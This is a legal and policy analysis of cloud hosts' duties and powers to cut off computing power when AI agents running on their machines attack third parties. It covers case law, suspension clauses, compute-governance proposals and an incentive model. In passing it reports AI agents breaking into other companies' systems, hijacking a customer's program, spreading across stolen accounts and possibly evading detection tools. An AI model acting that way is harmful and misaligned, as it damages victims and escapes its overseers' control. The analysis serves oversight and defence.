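The exceptions correspond roughly to role, contribution and promise. Capacity and benefit are not exceptions, so a company has no duty to rescue merely because it could help or is making money from the situation. The exceptions also mainly concern physical harm, and courts are more reluctant to award damages for carelessness that causes only financial loss. A host that ignored an attack on a hospital's life-support systems would therefore face greater legal risk than one that ignored the theft of source code.

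*Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) is the best-known case about a duty to protect a stranger. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the university's hospital in Berkeley that he planned to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar and then let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

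California's supreme court held that when a therapist knows, or by the standards of the profession should know, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone, the therapist must take reasonable care to protect that person. The therapist might meet this duty, often called a duty to warn, by warning the victim, informing the police or taking some other step, depending on the case. The duty arose from the therapist's relationship with the patient, even though the victim was a stranger to the therapist. The court also decided that the victim's safety outweighed the patient's privacy.

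*Tarasoff* is only an analogy, though a host resembles the therapist in some respects. It learns of the danger through a confidential relationship, and it may be able to work out who will be harmed. But therapists are trained to judge whether a patient is dangerous, and patients confide in them for treatment. A host rents out machines and usually does not know what its customers are thinking, let alone what intruders in those customers' systems are thinking.

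A later Californian case, *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), suggests a useful limit. The county released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in the neighbourhood and then did so. The state's supreme court found no duty to warn the public, because the threat was not against anyone the county could have identified. A host could have identified a likely victim if it saw a program repeatedly connecting to Hugging Face, but not if it saw one scanning the entire internet.

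### When supplying a service counts as helping a wrong

Even a company with no duty to rescue can be liable for helping someone else do wrong. *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) made such liability hard to prove against online services. A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub, and relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Twitter and Google. They argued that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money but did too little to remove it.

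The Supreme Court's official summary of *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), reproduced by Justia, lists three elements of aiding and abetting. Someone must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury, the defendant must have been generally aware of playing a part in it, and the defendant must have knowingly given substantial help. Courts consider knowledge and help together, so weaker evidence of one requires stronger evidence of the other. The family had alleged enough to satisfy the first two elements, but the Court unanimously ruled against them on the third because the companies had treated ISIS like any other user and had no close connection with the attack.

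The Court called the companies' behaviour "passive nonfeasance", meaning a failure to act. The family had identified no duty requiring such services to drop customers who used them for illegal purposes. The Court added that even if there had been such a duty, breaking it would not have turned the companies' distant inaction into help with this attack. The family's allegation that Google had shared advertising revenue with ISIS did not help their case either, because their complaint did not say how much.

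*Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?*, an article on the Transnational Litigation Blog, criticises the Court for treating the companies as if they had merely stood by. The criticism is stronger for a host because, while a social network may show somebody an extremist's post, a host's machine carries out the attacking program's instructions.

Three years later the Court went further in a case about internet piracy. Cox Communications provides internet service to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for music publishers and record labels sent Cox 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended some accounts, but it ended service to only 32 subscribers for piracy. It cut off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its system had stopped 98% of the piracy it identified.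 A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

On 25 March 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the finding of liability in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Justice Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for contributing to a customer's copyright infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. The music companies could have proved intent by showing that Cox had encouraged piracy or that its service had no other significant use, but they showed neither. Knowing about the piracy and failing to stop it was not enough to make Cox liable.

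Appeals courts had used a looser test, "knowledge plus material contribution", for more than 50 years. The Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected it, according to *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026).

All nine justices agreed that Cox should win, but Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, gave a different reason. She thought that ordinary aiding-and-abetting rules should still apply to copyright, and that these rules sometimes let a court infer intent from knowledge. If you hand somebody a gun knowing for certain that they will shoot someone, you can be liable for the shooting even if you did not want it to happen. Cox's knowledge was much vaguer, because it knew which connection a pirate had used but not whether the pirate was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password.

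### A host that has received a specific warning

Neither ruling settles what a host owes when a security company tells it that a particular program on one of its machines is attacking a particular hospital. *Cox* interprets copyright law and *Taamneh* interprets an anti-terrorism statute, although both draw on general principles that other courts are likely to consult. Sotomayor's discussion of certain knowledge offers a victim the most hope, but only two justices support it.

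The facts could be much worse for the host than for Cox. A precise warning would identify the program, and the host could stop it without cutting off a whole household. In *Getting Online Copyright Right*, Cotropia and Gibson (2026) defend the *Cox* ruling for companies that only carry data, which they compare to telephone and power companies. They say the ruling leaves a question open for platforms that store content, receive a specific notice and do nothing. A cloud host is more like those platforms than like a telephone company, although it often can't see its customers' files.

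*Taamneh* also depended heavily on the companies' distant relationship with ISIS. The law firm Paul, Weiss (2023) noted that the Court did not rule out future claims where the help was more "direct, active, and substantial". *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, another article on the Transnational Litigation Blog, suggests that banks may be more exposed than social networks because they know more about their customers. In 2021 an appeals court allowed such a claim against a Lebanese bank over rocket attacks by Hezbollah, though according to the article the court might now reconsider. A host that has negotiated a multi-billion-dollar contract with a developer, and perhaps invested in it, looks more like a bank than a social network in this respect.

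Continuing to supply a customer after a warning can count against a company. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court discussed an older case about a mail-order pharmacy that, despite warnings, sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 morphine tablets a month. A typical doctor bought 400 weaker tablets a year. The Court had held that the pharmacy could be guilty of helping the doctor deal in drugs. But the pharmacy had also offered him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, so ignoring the warnings was only part of its offence.

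Aiding and abetting is also harder to establish in an AI incident because it requires that somebody else committed a wrong, and an AI agent is not a legal person. If OpenAI never intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, it may have been careless, but it is hard to say that a host knowingly helped it to be careless. A victim might do better to argue that the host was itself careless in leaving the program running after the warning. *Taamneh* and *Cox* do not rule that out, since both were about responsibility for another party's wrong. The victim would still have to show that an exception to the no-rescue rule applies, and the strongest candidate is probably the continuing risk from the host's own machine.

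### Four companies, four different answers

A host that rents machines to the developer itself may have all five grounds for a duty. It can cut the developer off, its machines are running the agents, and the developer may be its largest customer. Its contract may include promises, though usually to the developer rather than the victims. Others may expect it to keep its customers under some control. But its capacity to act is limited by how little it can see from outside. Anthropic had to review its own test runs to find its models' break-ins, and its hosts could hardly have done better. The host's first duty is therefore to pass credible reports to the developer and insist on an answer. Its reason to suspend service becomes much stronger if the developer doesn't reply or admits that it can't stop the agents.

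The case is different when a stranger's agent has taken over a customer's program, as happened at Modal. The host may have no connection with the agent's developer and earn almost nothing from the program. But it may be able to pause the program without affecting anyone else, and the customer will often be grateful. A duty here would be harder to object to than in the first case, even though the host has much less at stake.

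The customer is also a victim, so the host should tell them what it has found and preserve the evidence before deleting anything. If the program does something important, such as running a clinic's website, the host may have to leave it running and block only its outgoing connections.

Suppose a rival lab has a tool that recognises traces left by a certain kind of agent, and it reads a public notice like the one Hugging Face published on 16 July. The only reason the lab might owe help is that it is able to give it. Under Singer's principle, it should offer to help if doing so requires little sacrifice, but the common law would let it stay silent. The sacrifice may not be small, since sharing the tool could reveal how the lab monitors its own models, and agents that learned how the tool works might evade it. The lab could avoid much of that risk by running the tool on the victim's logs itself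 and sharing only the results. Once it starts to help, it also takes on a legal duty to be careful, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against starting.

A chipmaker has the opposite combination. It profits enormously from AI, and its products contribute to nearly every incident, but after a sale it usually can't see what a chip is doing or turn it off. The gun makers in *Smith & Wesson* were in a similar position. Mexico accused them of helping dealers supply drug cartels. The Court rejected the claim partly because the makers sold to independent distributors and Mexico had not plausibly shown that the makers knew which dealers were breaking the law.

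A comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, also titled *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), objects that companies have little incentive to reduce harm to others when the harmful activity is profitable. This is a good argument for making chipmakers pay towards prevention or compensation, but paying doesn't give them a way to stop an agent that is already running. A chipmaker would have more to do if the agents were exploiting a flaw in its own chips or software, because it might then be the only company able to fix it.

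## Cutting off computing power: what hosts can do and what their contracts allow

Unlike a chipmaker, a host can cut off access to its machines at any moment. To do this well, it has to work out which customer's system is misbehaving, which of the machines that customer uses are involved, and what else depends on them. It usually knows who the customer is but rarely knows what a shutdown would break.

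### What a host can see

Billing records show who pays, how many chips they rent and for how long. These records are enough to identify a large AI developer, which will have negotiated its contract with the host's staff, but they may reveal little about a small account. Amazon's standard agreement for cloud customers requires only a valid email address and form of payment (AWS, 2026). If an agent had stolen somebody's login, the records would show the real customer's details.

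Hosts also record how customers use their hardware, partly for billing. Heim and colleagues note that these records could help investigators link a workload to a real person or company after an incident. The host can see which addresses a machine connects to and how much data it sends, though encryption usually hides the content. Thousands of short connections to one login page might come from an agent guessing passwords or from a company testing its own page, and the host would have to ask which it was.

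Hosts can often inspect a customer's workload, but their contracts may restrict this. AWS promises not to access customers' content unless it must do so to run its services or obey the law. Google Cloud (2025) has more freedom under its terms of service of 13 October 2025, which let it investigate any potential breach of its acceptable-use policy, including by reviewing the customer's applications and data. If a hospital complained about an attack, Google could inspect the suspect program, but Amazon would have to argue that it needed to do so to maintain its service.

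A host sees more of what its customers do when it sells access to an AI model than when it rents out bare machines. Google, for example, uses automated tools to detect abuse of its generative AI services and may log a customer's prompts to check for a violation. These measures are little help when a lab rents chips and runs its own model on them.

Google Cloud gives stolen keys, malware and phishing as examples of the abuse it acts on. These leave similar traces whichever customer they affect, so a host can write a detection rule for each. But an agent that spends two days looking for a way into another company's server may do nothing that matches a rule.

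### From a phone call to a closed account

A host's mildest option is to contact the customer. This breaks nothing, and it works well when the customer is a competent developer who doesn't know what its agents are doing. But it can be slow. Google's standard terms give a customer 24 hours to correct a breach of the acceptable-use policy. The agents in July took about 44 hours to get from Modal to Hugging Face's confidential data, so a 24-hour deadline would have expired before they reached it only if somebody had noticed the problem within the first 20 hours.

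OpenAI now sets itself a much shorter deadline. If its responders don't identify suspicious activity as a false alarm within 30 minutes, they must pause it, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

A warning can also reach the wrong reader. Google emails the owner of a suspended project, and an AI agent that had taken over the owner's account might see the message first. The host can avoid this by phoning a known member of the customer's staff.

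The host can also limit the machine's network access. Blocking connections to the victim barely disrupts the customer's business, but the agent may find another route. Blocking all outgoing connections is more effective, especially when the model is running somewhere else and sending commands to the rented machine, as in July. It also leaves the program in place for investigators to examine. But a shop whose machine can't reach its payment company can't sell anything, even if its website still loads.

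Revoking credentials means cancelling the passwords and keys that let people and programs into an account. This is a good remedy for a stolen key because the real customer can get a new one and carry on. Programs that relied on the old key will fail until somebody replaces it, and code that the agent has already started may keep running. The host can cancel only the keys to its own service, so if the agent found keys to other companies' services on the machine, those companies have to cancel them.

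Freezing a workload stops it but preserves its memory and files, which the host can then copy. This is much better for an investigation than switching the machine off, which would erase anything held only in memory. In July, OpenAI used preserved files to trace its link to Hugging Face. Freezing still takes the customer's program offline, and it is harder when a job runs across thousands of chips.

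The copy may also contain private information about the customer's users. Amazon promises not to disclose customers' content to third parties unless the law or a binding government order requires it. Amazon could therefore keep the copy as evidence, but could not give it to the victim without such a requirement.

Stopping the workload ends whatever the agent is doing on that machine, but the effect may not last. Cloud software often restarts failed programs automatically, and an agent that still controls the account may be able to start a new machine within minutes. If the workload is the model itself, stopping it also cuts off everyone else who uses the model, and if the model is widely used, that might include the hospital the host was trying to protect.

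The harshest step is to suspend or close the whole account. Under Google Cloud's *Project suspension guidelines*, Google can suspend one project, a user's access to its cloud, or a billing account and everything attached to it. In the most serious cases, it can disable a person's entire Google account, including their photos and stored files. Suspending a project shuts down all its workloads, including those unrelated to the problem.

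Closing an account can also destroy evidence. Google marks a suspended project for deletion after nine months. Amazon normally keeps a former customer's content for 30 days, but does not promise this when it ends the contract for cause.

Suspension may even lock out the person best able to fix the problem. In April, a Google customer complained on the company's security forum that Google had suspended a hijacked project and that the customer could no longer get in to revoke the stolen keys (vince5959, 2026, *Urgent*). This is one person's account of a dispute, but any host that locks out the owner along with the intruder risks the same result.

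The damage can be much larger when the customer is itself a host. Railway runs other people's applications, partly on Google's machines. On 19 May 2026 an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's main account, along with many others. *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), Railway's reconstruction of the outage, records that Google restored access at 22:29 UTC, ten minutes after Railway's staff identified the suspension. But Railway's services took about eight hours to recover. The disks, computers and network had to come back separately, and the network was not working again until about 01:30.

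The outage also spread to machines that Google did not own. Railway had workloads on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware, but the system that supplied the network routes to them ran on Google's cloud. Once the saved routes expired, those workloads were still running but nobody could reach them. InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026) put the number of users at 3 million and reported that they could not retrieve their backups during the outage.

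Railway's case shows that a host may misjudge how easily it can reverse a step. A single program may resume as soon as the host unfreezes it, while a large account can take hours to restart after a suspension of a few minutes.

### Why there is no single switch

After the outage, Railway began redesigning its systems so that losing any one cloud provider would not take it offline. This is sensible engineering, but the same design would help a misbehaving AI system survive a suspension.

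Suppose copies of an agent are running on five hosts, and each host has a 90% chance of stopping its copies within an hour. If those chances are independent, there is only a 59% chance that all five hosts succeed. If even one copy survives and can start others, the hosts that succeeded may have to begin again. In practice the chances would not be independent, because a good shared warning would help all five hosts, and an agent that could fool one host's monitoring would probably fool the others'.

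Stolen accounts make the problem worse because each host sees what looks like an ordinary customer. If a host had closed one of the outside accounts that OpenAI's agents used in July, the agents might have lost a route or a storage space, but they could have looked for another, and an innocent user would have lost their service.

The host of an agent's model has far more power to stop the agent than the host of one of its tools, though the model's host may be further from the visible damage. The most capable models need many specialised chips, which few stolen accounts provide, so an agent can spread its tools over many small accounts much more easily than it can move its model. In July, the model stayed on computers under OpenAI's control, and stopping it there would have stopped the agents wherever they were working.

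If the developer owns its data centres, the only outsiders that can cut off the system are the companies that supply electricity and internet connections. But doing so might also prevent the developer's staff from investigating or fixing the problem.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed in 2024 that AI chips should stop working without a valid licence, which could extend control to such a data centre. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist, but they would need strengthening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them, and countries with access to the chips would have to coordinate.

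MuleSoft, owned by the software company Salesforce, sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt a single request, session or agent, or a company's whole account, and then block the credentials the agent needs. This is far more precise than anything a host can do from outside, but it helps only if the company running the agents has adopted it.

### What the standard contracts allow

The table compares the terms that the three largest cloud providers publish for ordinary customers: Amazon's agreement of 1 June 2026, Google's terms of October 2025, and Microsoft's universal terms for online services, which cover Azure, as in force in February 2025. Google Cloud's change log lists no changes to the suspension clauses between October 2025 and June 2026.

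| | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main grounds for suspension | Security risk to its services or any third party; possible harm to other customers; possible legal liability; fraud; serious breach of contract | Breach of the acceptable-use policy; need to protect its services or other customers; suspected break-in; legal compliance | Breach of the acceptable-use policy |
| Notice | Can act as soon as it notifies the customer | 24 hours to correct a policy breach; none in advance for the other grounds | Reasonable notice, unless Microsoft believes it must act immediately |
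| Extent | All or part of the service | All or part, until the customer resolves the problem | Only as much as reasonably necessary |

Amazon has the clearest power to protect strangers, because it can suspend a customer who poses a security risk to "any third party". Google's emergency power covers only its own services and infrastructure, its other customers and those customers' users. If an agent on Google's machines attacked a hospital that had no connection with Google, the company would need another reason to skip the 24-hour wait before suspending service.

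Google may be able to suspend a customer without following its own 24-hour rule. It can suspend a customer immediately for breaking a separate list of restrictions, one of which forbids any use that violates the acceptable-use policy. Read literally, that covers the same violations as the 24-hour rule. A customer could reply that this reading makes the rule meaningless, a result courts usually try to avoid, but Google would have switched off the machines long before a court considered the argument. Google Cloud's FAQ also says that it may suspend a project without warning if a violation creates an emergency security issue.

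Microsoft's promise to suspend only as much as necessary is the best protection for a customer with one bad program among hundreds of good ones. The promise is a reason to block the program's connections rather than close the account, if blocking them would be enough to stop the attack.

The acceptable-use policies are broad enough to cover most AI incidents. In April 2024, Microsoft's policy barred customers from trying to gain unauthorised access to any service, device, data, account or network. Google Cloud (2025) forbids violating other people's legal rights and engaging in illegal activity. Amazon's agreement makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account, whether or not the customer authorised it. This leaves little room for a developer to object that it never tried to break into anything and that its agent did so unexpectedly.

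Google may be making a similar change. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to companies' terms, published an automated summary of an October 2026 revision that extends Google's restrictions to "AI Agents". Google defines that term separately for particular services, so the change may not cover every agent that a customer builds on rented machines.

#### Who bears the loss

Under the standard terms, the customer bears most of the cost of a suspension. Amazon may charge for the suspension period and gives no credit for the lost service. It accepts no liability to the customer for lost profits or unavailable service, and it limits most other claims to what the customer paid for the relevant services in the previous 12 months. Google Cloud's mid-2025 terms had a similar 12-month limit and also excluded liability for lost revenue. Microsoft's general customer agreement has a comparable limit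 for subscriptions.

The customer also bears much of the risk when the host does not act. If a victim sues Amazon over activity in a customer's account, the customer has to defend Amazon and cover its losses. Google's customers have a similar obligation when their applications or their breach of the acceptable-use policy caused the claim, unless Google itself broke the agreement.

Under these clauses, a host risks fairly little by suspending the wrong customer or failing to suspend the right one, but some risk remains. A small business whose account an agent has hijacked may be unable to pay a large claim, and a victim can still sue the host directly. A host that suspends too readily may also lose customers. Railway plans to keep Google only as a backup, and InfoQ quotes a Railway customer who moved to Azure in an emergency.

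#### A right to act, not a duty

None of these suspension clauses requires the host to act. Google says it will notify a customer of a policy breach, but only that it "may" suspend the service after 24 hours. A victim also could not easily rely on the contract, because Google's mid-2025 terms gave third parties no benefits unless the terms expressly said so.

Customers, by contrast, do have to police their own users. Under Amazon's agreement, a customer that learns that one of its users has caused a violation must suspend that user's access immediately. If a customer's main business is hosting other people's content or sales, Google requires it to publish rules, provide a way to report violations and review the reports promptly. A company like Modal could therefore have a contractual duty to cut off a user if it rented its machines from Amazon. It would owe that duty to Amazon, not to the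 victim, and Amazon would have no matching duty to cut off the company.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Incident Handling Procedures* found no widely accepted way of dividing responsibility between cloud hosts and their customers during an incident. Hosts and customers usually leave the matter to their contracts. The paper cites a Cloud Security Alliance proposal that the customer lead the response when the problem is in an application the customer runs on the host's platform. This makes sense for an ordinary software fault, because the customer knows the application best, but it works badly when the customer is a developer that has lost control of its agent or doesn't know that anything is wrong.

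A host could promise to do more, such as answering credible reports within an hour or pausing a workload if the developer doesn't reply. Some writers want the law to require such measures, while critics worry about the surveillance this might involve, but a host and its customer could agree to them without legislation.

### What the large labs' contracts contain

The standard terms are probably a poor guide to what would happen between Amazon and Anthropic. Amazon can end its ordinary agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice, which a lab that had committed to Amazon for ten years, as Anthropic has, would be unlikely to accept. Google's published terms do not apply to a customer that has signed a separate "offline" version.

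The amounts Anthropic has committed to its hosts are public, but the suspension clauses in those contracts don't appear to be. It is therefore unknown whether a large lab gets more notice than an ordinary customer, or whether its host has agreed to suspend it only in an emergency. Musk's posts about SpaceX's right to reclaim its computers suggest that at least one contract contains, or was meant to contain, a special ground for withdrawing computing power, but the posts don't include its wording.

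A large lab will probably differ from a small customer in two ways. It will have named contacts at the host, so a phone call should work better, and it will want limits on suspension, because an eight-hour outage could affect millions of people. Both differences would make the host more inclined to talk to the lab before suspending service. Talking first is usually right, but the contract should also provide for a case in which nobody at the lab can stop the system.

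### Amazon and Parler, January 2021

Parler, a social network popular with American conservatives, ran on Amazon's cloud. On 9 January 2021, three days after the attack on the U.S. Capitol, Amazon told Parler that it would suspend service late the next day. Amazon said that it had reported 98 posts encouraging violence to Parler over several weeks, and that Parler had no effective way of removing such material.

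Parler went offline and sued. It argued that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach, and that Amazon had treated it worse than Twitter, another Amazon customer. On 21 January Judge Barbara Rothstein, in the federal court in Seattle, refused to order Amazon to restore the service while the case continued. Parler had not denied that some of its content broke Amazon's rules, and she read the contract as letting Amazon suspend or terminate the service immediately for such violations. She answered the comparison with Twitter by noting that Amazon did not host Twitter's main feed.

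This was a preliminary ruling, not a final judgment on the contract. Parler dropped the federal case in March and began another in state court. But the ruling suggests that a customer will struggle to get a quick court order against a host that has documented a breach and acted under a clear clause. Amazon's 2026 agreement still allows immediate suspension, but Amazon can immediately end the contract over such a problem only if the customer can't fix it or hasn't fixed it within 30 days.

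The evidence was unusually easy to check because anyone at Amazon could read Parler's posts. With an AI agent, the host might have only a pattern of connections and a complaint from a stranger. Although its final notice was short, Amazon also acted only after weeks of correspondence, once the posts had become a national controversy.

The suspension kept Parler offline for five weeks and did it serious commercial damage, but in mid-February it came back on another company's machines. That may be a reasonable outcome for a social network, but a host dealing with a dangerous agent would need to warn other hosts before the customer, or the agent, approached them.

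### Microsoft and the Israeli military, 2025

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The unit had reportedly collected millions of calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a review, and on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit within Israel's defence ministry.

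Smith said that Microsoft's terms forbade using its technology for the mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft had reviewed its own business records, including financial documents and internal messages, but not the customer's content. It found evidence supporting parts of the newspaper's report, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. A host may therefore be able to learn a good deal about a customer without opening its files, at least when the two have worked closely together and have years of correspondence.

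But Microsoft had to know what to look for. In May it had said that an earlier review found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza, and admitted that it couldn't see how customers used software on their own servers. The journalists' sources inside the unit and at Microsoft gave them information that billing records would not contain.

Microsoft took seven weeks from the first report to the announcement. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had moved the recordings out of Azure within days of the August article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. If so, the suspension ended only Microsoft's part in the activity. A misbehaving agent could do far more damage in seven weeks, although its host would have less reason to worry about the diplomatic consequences of a mistake.

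Microsoft also kept the suspension narrow, leaving other services for the Israeli military in place, including cybersecurity work. Critics thought the suspension didn't go far enough, but it is a useful precedent for AI incidents because it shows that a host can withdraw particular services from a very large customer without ending the whole relationship.

Amazon and Microsoft were both responding to people's deliberate actions. Neither host had to decide whether a customer was attacking someone by accident, and neither customer needed help regaining control of its own system.

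### Suspensions in 2026

No large host is publicly known to have suspended a customer in 2026 over an AI agent's conduct. In July, OpenAI stopped its own test runs, and there is no public record that Modal suspended its customer's program during the attack.

Google's suspension of Railway is therefore the most useful recent evidence about speed, even though it did not involve an AI agent. An automated system wrongly cut off a large customer without warning, as quickly as an AI incident might require. The faster a host wants to act, the more it will have to rely on such systems, and the more it will need someone on duty who can reverse their mistakes.

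Hosts may have suspended agents' accounts without announcing it. They do not generally publish such decisions, and the affected customers may prefer to keep them private. Months of outages, complaints and forum posts would probably expose the suspension of a major lab, but if a host suspended a small account that an agent had hijacked, nobody outside the host might learn why.

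## When cutting off computing power should be required by law

Standard cloud contracts let each provider decide whether to suspend a customer. Since 2023, some researchers have argued that the law should give providers less choice, at least when dealing with the few customers who train or run the most capable models.

### Hosts as intermediaries for regulators

The idea began with a proposal for identity checks. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) pointed out that American hosts did not have to verify customers' identities before renting them advanced AI chips. Banks must do so under know-your-customer rules, which help catch money launderers. Egan and Heim wanted the US government to set a threshold of computing power above which hosts would have to identify every customer, keep records, and report anyone who matched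 an official high-risk profile. One aim was to close a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying certain chips but not from renting them.

The threshold applied to training, and Egan and Heim left the running of finished models for later work. That is a large gap for AI incidents, since an agent does its damage while it runs. They did foresee, in a footnote, that an AI model might try to obtain computers to copy itself, and they suggested checking that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That check might stop an agent from opening an account under an invented name, but it would not have stopped the agents in July, which used a program belonging to a real Modal customer.

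In 2024, Heim and colleagues gave hosts four jobs:

- **Securers** protect models and data from theft and sabotage.
- **Record keepers** retain information about who used how much computing power.
- **Verifiers** check what customers tell them, for example whether several small training runs are really one large one.
- **Enforcers** restrict customers who break the rules, by slowing a workload, reducing its share of the chips or stopping it.

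Governments already use private companies in this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, banks keep records and block illicit transfers, and the law requires hosts to report images of child sexual abuse. Heim and colleagues think this approach suits frontier AI because it needs so many chips. A rule could cover a handful of very large customers and leave ordinary businesses alone.

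The airline comparison works better for identity checks than for emergencies. An airline can refuse a passenger whose documents are not in order, but a host facing a runaway agent has to interpret behaviour it can barely see. Heim and colleagues rate closing a customer's account as highly feasible, but they say a host cannot currently act against a particular model for behaving dangerously without looking at the customer's code or data. A law could therefore require hosts to suspend an account that someone else has identified long before it could sensibly require them to find the account themselves. The paper allows for this, since it separates verification from enforcement and lets hosts act on information from law enforcement agencies.

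President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, adopted part of the scheme. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule under which hosts would report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. Each report would include the customer's name, address, source of payment and internet addresses. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The proposed rule also rested on an order from Trump's first term, so the revocation did not necessarily end it, but *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) still described it as a draft that autumn. In December 2024 senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which had a section on overseeing hosts. It lapsed when that Congress ended about two weeks later.

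Even if the reporting rule had taken effect, it would have covered only training by foreigners, so the government would have learned nothing from it about an American lab whose agents had escaped its control.

### The privacy objection

Lu's main concern is that the proposed rule required hosts to flag models based on what they might be able to do. A host can't judge this from the number of chips a customer uses, so it might have to read the customer's code or training data.

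The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. It does not normally restrict private companies, but a host that searched its customers' files only because the government told it to might count as the government's agent. American courts give less protection to information people have given to a business. Lu thinks this principle would let the government collect figures such as processing power and training time, but not the contents of encrypted files.

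Lu also argues that a law forcing hosts to write decryption tools might unconstitutionally compel them to speak, because courts have treated computer code as a form of expression. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell confidential computing, which processes data in sealed-off hardware so that the host can't read it. A duty to inspect everything might force them to weaken a service that customers buy for security.

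Heim and colleagues reply that their scheme concerns a small number of companies, and that privacy laws protect companies' data less strictly than individuals'. This answer is reasonable for a training run, but a lab running a finished model is also processing its users' conversations, and a host that inspected the workload during an incident might see them.

Lu's objection is therefore strong against a duty to search for misbehaving agents. It is much weaker against a duty to suspend an account after a specific report, because the host needs to know only which account is involved and perhaps where its traffic is going. A host that already looks for attacks to protect its own network is also less like a government agent, because it has its own reason to look. If lawmakers respected the objection and required no searches, the law would not address attacks that nobody reports.

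### Why a host may wait too long

A host with a precise report may still hesitate to cut off computing power, because it bears only a small part of the harm. The following example uses invented numbers to show how large this effect could be.

Suppose an alarm suggests that a customer's agents are about to do serious damage. If the alarm is true, suspending the account averts $2 billion of harm. If it is false, the suspension costs $50 million. Let *p* be the probability that the alarm is true. In millions of dollars, suspension is worthwhile for society as a whole when:

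*p* × 2,000 > (1 − *p*) × 50

This gives a threshold of 50/2,050, or about 2.4%.

Now suppose the host bears only 1% of the harm from an attack, perhaps through lawsuits and a damaged reputation, but the full cost of a false alarm. It saves itself $20 million by stopping a real attack and loses $50 million by acting on a false alarm. It will therefore wait to cut off computing power until the probability of an attack reaches 50/70, or about 71%.

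In most of the cases a host is likely to meet, suspending the account would benefit society but lose the host money. At a probability of 10%, suspension is worth $155 million to society on average but costs the host $43 million, so a host that considered only its own finances would not suspend the account.

#### Fines, immunity and compensation

A legal duty backed by a fine makes inaction more expensive. If the host had to pay $100 million for ignoring a true alarm, its threshold would fall to 29%. Lowering the threshold to 2.4% would require a fine of $1.98 billion.

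The law could instead fine a host for ignoring any alarm above the 2.4% threshold, even if the alarm proved false. A fine of about $49 million would then be enough if the regulator caught every failure, or about $194 million if it caught one in four. But the regulator would have to work out how likely the attack had looked at the time, which is hard because people who know how an incident ended tend to think the warning signs were obvious.

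Immunity would protect the host from lawsuits over good-faith suspensions, but not from losing annoyed customers. If the host would still lose $10 million of business, its threshold for suspending would be 33%. If immunity removed every cost to the host, the host could suspend customers on the slightest suspicion and leave them to bear the losses.

A host that has to compensate wrongly suspended customers has another reason to wait. If a public or industry fund compensates them instead, the host can act sooner. In this example, the fund would ideally cover 99% of the cost of a wrongful suspension. The host would then bear 1% of the harm from waiting and 1% of the harm from acting, so its threshold for acting would match society's.

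| Rule | Host's loss from ignoring a true alarm | Host's loss from acting on a false one | Host suspends above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | $20 million | $50 million | 71% |
| Immunity from lawsuits | $20 million | $10 million | 33% |
| $100 million fine | $120 million | $50 million | 29% |
| Fine and immunity together | $120 million | $10 million | 8% |
| Fund covers 99% of mistakes | $20 million | $0.5 million | 2.4% |

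The fund would shift the cost of false alarms without reducing it. It would also have to exclude developers whose own carelessness set off the alarm, or developers would have less reason to be careful.

#### Where the example is too simple

The example assumes that suspension costs nothing when the alarm is true, although innocent users would lose their service then too. If suspension costs $50 million either way, society's threshold rises only slightly, to 2.5%. But the host would never suspend anyone voluntarily, because even an attack that was certain to happen would cost it only $20 million.

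It also exaggerates what a host would pay for wrongly suspending a small customer, since standard contracts put most of that loss on the customer. Hosts may therefore be too quick to suspend small accounts, even though they are too slow to suspend a lab that spends billions with them. A law that made all hosts quicker to suspend customers would make the problem worse for small accounts.

Society's threshold is as low as 2.4% only because the potential harm is $2 billion. If the agents were about to steal code worth $5 million, the threshold would be 91%, and a duty to suspend the account on weak evidence would do more harm than good. Even with $2 billion at stake, a 2.4% threshold means accepting about 40 mistaken suspensions for each correct one at the margin. That may be justified, but customers might not tolerate it for long.

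Finally, a host can pause service briefly instead of suspending the account or ignoring the alarm. If a ten-minute pause would cost the host $1 million when the alarm was false, and would give it enough time to stop a real attack, the host would be willing to pause when the probability of a real attack was about 5%, even without a new law. A legal duty is most useful for severe harms that a short pause can't deal with.

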